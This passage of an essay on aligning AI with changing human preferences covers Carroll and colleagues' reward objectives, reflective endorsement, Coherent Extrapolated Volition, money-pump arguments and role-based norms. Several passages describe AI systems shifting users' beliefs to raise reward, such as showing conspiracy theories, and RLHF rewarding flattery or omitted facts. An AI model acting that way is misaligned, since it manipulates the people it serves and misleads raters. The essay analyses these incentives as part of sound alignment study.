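- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind.

The standard model has one reward function, which the system's actions cannot change. Here the action affects θ′, and therefore how the person will judge what happens. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Derek's problem is normatively ambiguous.

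They compare eight objectives that a developer could give the system. The third column applies each to Derek with the numbers above:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What happens to Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Office (0 beats −80) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Office (0 beats −100) | Ignores earlier objections |
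| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Poetry (100 beats 0) | Can lock in old values or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Poetry (100 beats 0) | Can't aim to improve on that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Office | May permit little except inaction |
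| Myopic reward | The present person's, one step ahead | Poetry at first (10 beats 0) | Misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the person could reach | Office | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a course of action only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then picks an acceptable course that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Derek's poet self would object to poetry, so the assistant must do nothing.

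The office results for real-time and final reward depend on where zero falls on the rating scale. Suppose we subtract 20 from both of ambitious Derek's ratings, so that a year of poetry is worth −10 to him and a year at the office −20. He still prefers poetry by 10 points. But ten years at the office now total −200, while ten years of poetry total −100 under both objectives, so the assistant should make him a poet. However many times ambitious Derek compares poetry with the office, his comparisons can't determine which set of ratings is right, because, as we saw with the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Initial reward avoids this problem because the same self rates both lives.

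The incentive to change people is clearest in another of their examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. A system that maximises real-time reward over three rounds will show him the theories despite the initial loss, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. A system that maximises final reward will do so even if there is only one round, because Bob will approve of having been shown the theories once he believes them.

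Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles final reward, since raters judge a response after reading it. Training therefore rewards a language model for whatever makes the rater approve by the end, which can include flattery, a tone of authority or leaving out awkward facts. This comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, and Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF under myopic reward because each judgment may cover only one response. Reward modelling can also resemble initial reward if developers fit the reward model once and then train against it for a long time.

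Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It would stop a system from taking several rounds to convert Bob, but a system that looks one step ahead may still serve clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two states of mind, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change the person if the new state offers a higher average reward than any available without the change.

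We can't tell from the mathematics which changes are bad, either. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with a demanding course that Bob dreads and later values, the numbers could stay the same. Most of us would want the assistant to encourage the course, or at least not to treat it like propaganda. The two cases differ in how the experience changes Bob and whether what he comes to believe is true, and neither is represented in the rewards.

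### Judging from the final state

Kanwal and Tran build on this work by restricting what a system may do to people while it pursues their well-being. Their condition of reflective endorsement looks at a whole course of events from the person's preferences at its end. In symbols,

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preference state at the final time T, and D is their dissatisfaction in retrospect. D is large if the person would then prefer some other course that had been readily available. The number ε is how much dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate.

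Derek fails this test whichever life he leads. After ten years of poetry he would rather have stayed at the office, and after ten years at the office he would rather have been a poet, by 100 points in each case. Because the margins are equal, any limit on them either forbids both lives or allows both, so the test can't be used to choose between them. Unlike final reward, the test doesn't depend on where each self puts zero, because it compares two lives from one point of view.

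Bob shows the opposite problem, since a contented conspiracy theorist passes easily. Kanwal and Tran therefore make reflective endorsement only one of five conditions:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may move the person's preferences away from a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the person's factual errors worse.
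- Empowerment tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the theories are false, and bounded influence might protect him even if nobody can prove they are false. For Derek, bounded influence favours the office if the baseline is an assistant that does nothing, but it could favour poetry if the baseline is a good human mentor, who might have encouraged him to write. Coherence counts against the office, where Derek acts against his greatest ambition every day. The result depends on the baseline and the limits, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone already facing addiction, discrimination or violence.

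The result also depends on the date of the final judgment, T, so a developer who can choose T can determine the result. Poetry passes if the assessment comes after Derek's first year of writing, before his feelings change, but fails if it comes nine years later.

### Where most positions agree

Most of these positions would let a later judgment replace an earlier one under four conditions:

- The person is answering the same question about the same options.
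- They have learned something that their earlier self would have considered relevant.
- They can see both answers and still prefer the later one.
- The change didn't come from deception or pressure, or from a system that gains by the new answer.

The man with the peanut allergy meets all four conditions, as does the person in the earlier study who lowered a rating after learning that the chatbot had described a repealed policy. In both cases the earlier self would agree to the correction, so it hardly matters whether the later judgment replaces the earlier one because it is better evidence or because it has more authority.

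Savage met the third and fourth conditions but learned no new fact about the gambles. Someone who thinks consistency is part of being rational will accept his correction, while Infante and colleagues would say only that he settled on preferences he could live with. People disagree about Derek's case even when they agree on every fact, because his two selves want different lives.

Instructions meant to bind a later self are even harder to handle. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If her doctor has just told her the health problems are gone, nearly everyone would have the assistant follow the new request. If nothing has changed except that she is hungry, this is the situation her first instruction was meant for, and the assistant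 has to decide whether respecting Alice means refusing her or ordering the burger.

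## Can AI be aligned with what people would endorse on reflection?

AI can partly be aligned with what people would endorse on reflection. Reflection gives it a usable target when nearly every sensible way of thinking a question through leads to the same answer. When a person's preferences form a cycle, or when their answer depends on what they consider first, they may endorse several answers equally on reflection, and somebody has to choose among them.

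### From informed desires to extrapolated volition

The view is older than reward learning. Many philosophers have held that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid thought about those facts, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. A man who has dreaded dogs since one bit him at age four might lose the dread after enough calm thought about how rarely dogs bite, in which case the dread is not rational by Brandt's definition.

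In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want the actual you to want. This can differ from what she would want for herself, because the two of you have different needs. For example, a version of you who speaks perfect Italian doesn't need a phrasebook, but she would want you to pack one. Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory, and *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses Railton's version as the "advice model".

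*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends the idea from one person to everyone alive. It proposes giving a superintelligent AI the goal of doing what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed their views together. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

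Missing facts explain only the easy cases. Suppose Fred also decides to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This goes further than the diamond example because it puts Fred's wish to be free of hatred ahead of his wish to kill Steve.

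Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

A preference cycle is a clear case of muddle. "Coherent" refers to agreement between people, so the system would act only on extrapolated wishes that many people share.

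Later proposals are more modest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that would infer what a person would want after learning more or thinking harder, but presents this as only a partial solution. It also cites moral graph elicitation, a method introduced by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) in which people judge which of two values is wiser to follow in a given situation. These judgments are considered, but pooling them can still produce a majority cycle, as pooling ordinary preferences can.

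### Approval given and approval predicted

Reflective endorsement can mean approval that a person has given or approval that they would give. The shoppers who rated a chatbot again after learning whether their television had the feature they wanted gave the first kind. Nobody can observe what a person would approve of after a century of studying ethics, so a system has to predict it.

Actual approval can be mistaken, and flattery or pressure can produce it, but it is on record and the person who gave it can withdraw it. A prediction of ideal approval is much harder to challenge. If a user objects to what the system does for him, its designers can always say that he would agree if he thought about it for longer. Surgeons may not use this argument to operate on a competent patient who refuses, however sure they are that she would consent if she knew as much about medicine as they do.

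Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit for human beings. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky would let a well-designed AI look further ahead, mainly to warn of future regret.

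### The money pump

Would a person who reflected properly still have cyclic preferences? In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, most people who saw that their choices conflicted with transitivity removed the conflict, though some may have done so only because they felt they were supposed to. The best-known argument that they were right to remove it is the money pump.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins in 1955 with an academic who has a job offer and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, since each time she gains rank for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. She starts with A, and the dean makes three offers:

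1. She pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. She pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She pays $20 to exchange B for A.

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would pay at least a tiny amount to get it, so she can't escape by refusing to pay anything.

She can avoid losing money by looking ahead. Suppose the first two exchanges are free and only the third costs money. If she reaches the third offer with B, she will pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A minus the fee, which she likes less than C. So she accepts the first exchange, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

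Gustafsson's answer is to put the payment first. The dean now offers to leave her with A for $20. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B free of charge, and if she refuses that too, he offers to exchange A for C free of charge. She knows all this in advance and works backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accept |
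| Second | B | C, from the third offer | Accept |
| First | A minus $20 | B, from the second offer | Accept |

She pays $20 at once for a contract she could have kept by saying no three times. If her preferences are strong enough to stay the same despite small changes in the terms, she loses more than $1,000,000 in a longer version of the scheme.

Earlier money pumps against people with foresight relied on the assumption that a person would keep choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to remove this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In the scheme above, the first acceptance ends the game, so the argument needs only the assumption that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

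### Ways out of the pump

She could decide on her way to the dean's office to refuse every offer, and then do it. This works, but when the third offer arrives she will have to turn down C for A, although she prefers C. Gustafsson rules the plan out by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Someone who thinks that making a plan is itself a reason to follow it will reject that assumption, and the argument fails without it.

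She could also distinguish the options more finely. Perhaps she prefers A minus $20 to B, but prefers B to the indignity of paying $20 for something she could have had for nothing. In that case, she would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson objects that if every difference in circumstances can make a new option, no pattern of choices could count as inconsistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

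Preferences that appear to form a cycle can sometimes be consistent. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He may feel like a coward for staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering. If so, he is comparing four options, because staying at home as a coward is a separate option, and his preferences contain no cycle. Similarly, a rater could find a chatbot's answer about mixing cleaning products fine next to a vaguer answer, but negligent next to one that warns about toxic fumes. A developer who dismissed the resulting cycle as an error would overlook a real consideration behind the rater's judgments.

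Hardly anyone meets such a dean, and Gustafsson doesn't claim that they do, or that cyclic preferences usually have bad effects. He holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. This makes his argument harder to refute but less useful to a developer. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show how much a cycle would harm chatbot users, so a developer who wants to remove cycles from training data for those users' sake needs another reason.

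### Could a cycle be correct?

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" may be intransitive. If they are right, a perfectly thoughtful person could have cyclic preferences because each option in the cycle really is better than the next.

Their best-known cases involve pain. Ten years of torture seems worse than one year of very slightly more intense torture. A hundred years of slightly milder pain seems worse again. After enough steps, the pain has become a mild headache that lasts for an unimaginably long time. Each step seemed to make things worse, yet many people would choose the headache over the year of torture. Temkin argues that this happens because the considerations that matter in a comparison depend on which two outcomes are being compared. Duration decides the comparison at each step, since the two pains are almost equally intense, but when the torture is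 compared directly with the headache, the difference in intensity matters more.

Baumann (2022) similarly argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitive preferences only in some cases, because the value people place on a difference between options needn't grow in proportion to the difference. For example, suppose the renter from the first section gains 2 points from saving ten minutes and 4 from saving twenty, but loses 1 point from paying an extra £60 and 5 from paying an extra £120. She gains a point overall each time she pays £60 more to save ten minutes, but loses a point if she makes both moves at once.

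Critics can question the judgments about pain. Nobody can imagine a headache that lasts for millions of years, so people may judge it better than torture because they fail to add up the pain. Or one step in the chain may cross a real threshold, even if nobody can say which. The renter example is harder to dismiss because all its numbers are small and familiar.

The money pump is also an objection to Temkin and Rachels, because a person whose preferences followed a circular "better than" would pay the dean. Defenders of their view must reject one of Gustafsson's assumptions or accept that a rational person sometimes prefers the worse option. If either reply succeeds, some cycles would remain after any amount of reflection, and a reward model that turned them into scores would misrepresent even the most careful raters.

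### Three ways to break a cycle

Suppose, however, that the renter finds the money pump convincing and wants a consistent ranking. She can give up any one of her three preferences, for reasons such as these:

| Preference she gives up | New ranking | A reason she might have |
|---|---|---|
| £900 flat over £1,020 flat | £1,020, £960, £900 | The time saved is worth £120 after all |
| £960 flat over £900 flat | £900, £1,020, £960 | She budgeted £900, and if she goes over it she may as well save the most time |
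| £1,020 flat over £960 flat | £960, £900, £1,020 | Any rent above £1,000 would leave her short |

All three reasons are sensible, and she already knows the rents and the journey times. The money pump gives her a reason to drop one of her preferences, but not any particular one. She could also declare all three flats equally good, which would remove the cycle, but then her preferences wouldn't help her choose.

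The strength of a preference is a poor guide to whether someone would keep it on reflection. A person may have a strong habit of buying the cheapest thing and a weak but well-considered belief that they shouldn't. A natural rule for resolving a cycle is to drop the weakest preference, but this can remove one that people would keep. In the 80/70/60 example, this means ignoring the 60% who prefer C to A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C.

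Someone who believes that some options really are better than others might hope to use those beliefs to repair their preferences. Nissan-Rozen's *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) shows that this can go badly wrong. The agent in the paper accepts transitivity, finds that their expressed preferences are intransitive, and believes in a "betterness" relation that doesn't depend on those preferences. It seems reasonable that the agent's revisions should be sensitive to their beliefs about what is better. Nissan-Rozen imposes two conditions on that sensitivity, describing them as natural, and proves that if there are infinitely many alternatives, the agent must end up indifferent between all but two of them.

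Almost nobody is indifferent between nearly everything, so anyone who accepts transitivity and has infinitely many alternatives to rank must give up at least one of the two conditions or the belief in independent betterness. The theorem requires infinitely many alternatives, so it doesn't apply to a rater making comparisons among twenty answers consistent. It is more of a problem for the hope that a general method of reflection could repair someone's preferences over everything that might happen.

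Economists have a more cautious way to repair a cycle: keep only the preferences that the cycle doesn't disturb. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well as the second against every available option. The renter's £960 flat beats the £900 flat, but it loses to the £1,020 flat, which the £900 flat beats. So the rule doesn't rank the £960 and £900 flats against each other, and it leaves the other two pairs unranked for the same reason. If she also sees a damp flat at £1,100 that she likes less than all the others, the rule puts that flat last.

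Nishimura proves that this is the only rule with a certain set of sensible properties. It is a good way to avoid inventing preferences the renter doesn't have, but she still has to choose a flat, and the rule doesn't determine which of the three she should take.

### Why reflection may not converge

The order in which people think about things can determine where they end up. Imagine someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who settles the pairs one at a time, keeping each preference unless it contradicts what she has already settled:

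| Pairs she settles first | Preference she then drops | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, then B–C | C over A | A, B, C |
| B–C, then C–A | A over B | B, C, A |
| C–A, then A–B | B over C | C, A, B |

She has the same information and follows the same rule each time. Each final ranking is consistent, so once she reaches one, she has no reason to reconsider it. Order had a similar effect on real people, including philosophers, in the trolley experiment.

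Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full-information theories can't avoid this problem by appealing to an adviser who knows everything at once, because no such adviser could make the comparisons required. To compare two lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside, and there seem to be two ways she could learn this. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them, each one changes how she experiences the next. A villager's contentment may depend on not knowing what life is like elsewhere, so someone who remembers being a concert pianist in Vienna can't experience it as he does. If she forgets each life before starting another, she must recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives, and there is little reason to trust her judgment in that state.

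An adviser who survived the process might also be a poor judge of ordinary lives. She could see our lives the way we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead. Railton's distinction between what she wants for herself and what she wants for us doesn't remove this worry, because her harsh judgment is about our lives.

Connie Rosati raised a different objection to these theories in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Vast experience may change your fully informed self so much that she becomes somebody else, with no more authority to advise you than an experienced stranger. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include ideals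 about what kind of person to be. If you want to become more patient, your fully informed self should begin from that wish, which gives you a reason to listen to her. This reply is convincing for someone whose ideals are clear and compatible, but it helps less with someone like Carroll and colleagues' Derek, whose earlier and later selves want different lives.

Someone also has to decide what counts as reflection. Reading history presumably counts and a blow to the head doesn't, but a year in a monastery or a week of argument with a brilliant demagogue is harder to classify. If people's present opinions decide what counts, their present mistakes will influence the answer. Using their improved opinions instead is circular, because we would first need to know how to improve them. It also isn't enough for people to approve of the process afterward, because converts to a cult usually approve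 of their conversion.

Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He writes that different possible future versions of Fred would probably build different AIs, that programmers must choose the starting procedure, and that different starting procedures may lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the world is a good place to live. But that makes "a good place to live" the standard for acceptable results, and this standard comes from our present judgment, before any extrapolation.

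### Acting only where the answers agree

Defenders don't need every form of reflection to reach the same result. All three of the renter's consistent rankings put the damp flat last, so a system could steer her away from it without knowing which ranking she would settle on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, limits the AI to things that most extrapolated people would predictably want. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else.

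Yudkowsky adds in his essay that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes. A strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might also outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. The system should leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

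Within two days of writing these safeguards, Yudkowsky had decided that the rules about how much agreement the system needs might not belong in the initial design, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace that design with a better one.

The approach suits decisions where one outcome is far worse than the rest and waiting does little harm. Few of the choices a chatbot makes are like that. If the renter asks which flat to take, an assistant that recommends none of them still has to list them in some order, and she may give more thought to the first. She could also lose a flat while keeping her options open, because other people are viewing the same ones.

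Agreement also depends on which kinds of reflection are on the list. If the list includes a procedure that turns people into ascetics, the procedures may no longer agree on whether comfort is good. If the designers leave it out, the agreement partly reflects their decision. Defenders can fairly answer that most concepts have clear cases despite their blurred edges. Geographers disagree about where hills end and mountains begin, but they agree that Everest is a mountain. Torturing people for fun is probably a clear case, since hardly any process that deserves to be called reflection would lead people to endorse it. How an assistant should weigh honesty against kindness in a message to a grieving friend is probably not a clear case.

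### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They accept that a system can sometimes aim at informed preferences, such as when someone has a fact wrong. But when a person's values change through drift, deliberate effort or oppression, the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. They therefore propose aligning each system with the norms appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

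They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters' choices are evidence about a standard the developer supplied, such as helpfulness. On this view, a cycle in the data is a sign that the standard is unclear or has conflicting parts, and the developer can try to fix it by rewriting the instructions.

The proposal works well for the renter. It describes a good assistant as one that admits it is unsure what a person wants, accepts that some options can't be ranked, and helps the person choose without pretending to know which option is best. Such an assistant could show her that her three choices form a cycle, explain how much money and time each flat would take, and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't have to know which ranking an ideal version of her would reach.

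Derek's case is harder. The ideal assistant lets a person's values grow and change in acceptable ways, and doesn't manipulate the person. But we can't tell whether encouraging Derek to write poetry is support or interference until somebody decides what makes a change acceptable. The researchers say society will have to work out the details collectively.

For systems that affect many people, the researchers want everyone with a stake to negotiate the norms. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that can write stories using copyrighted material, but the researchers suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. They argue that mutual respect requires taking ownership seriously, and that everyone would prefer such a policy on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. The second argument relies on what people would prefer on reflection, which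 is the idea that norms were supposed to replace.

Some of the difficulty goes away. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can still agree to drive on the same side of the road, and a short list of rules is much easier to negotiate than a ranking of every possible outcome. Different communities can also run different systems, as long as each system has little effect on outsiders. And because the people involved really exist, they can object to a draft and ask for changes when they see how it works.

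The remaining difficulty shifts to the negotiation. If three groups rank three possible rules the way the friends ranked their dinner options, every rule loses a vote to one of the others. Requiring unanimous agreement avoids that cycle but lets anyone who benefits from the existing rules block any change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a stricter philosophical test, under which a norm is fair if nobody could reasonably reject it, but people would still have to argue about what is reasonable.

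When no agreement exists, or negotiating one is impractical, the researchers suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Developers can't avoid this entirely, since no contract covers every situation. But they then have to predict the outcome of a discussion that never took place, and decide who would have taken part, what they would have known and which question they would have discussed first.
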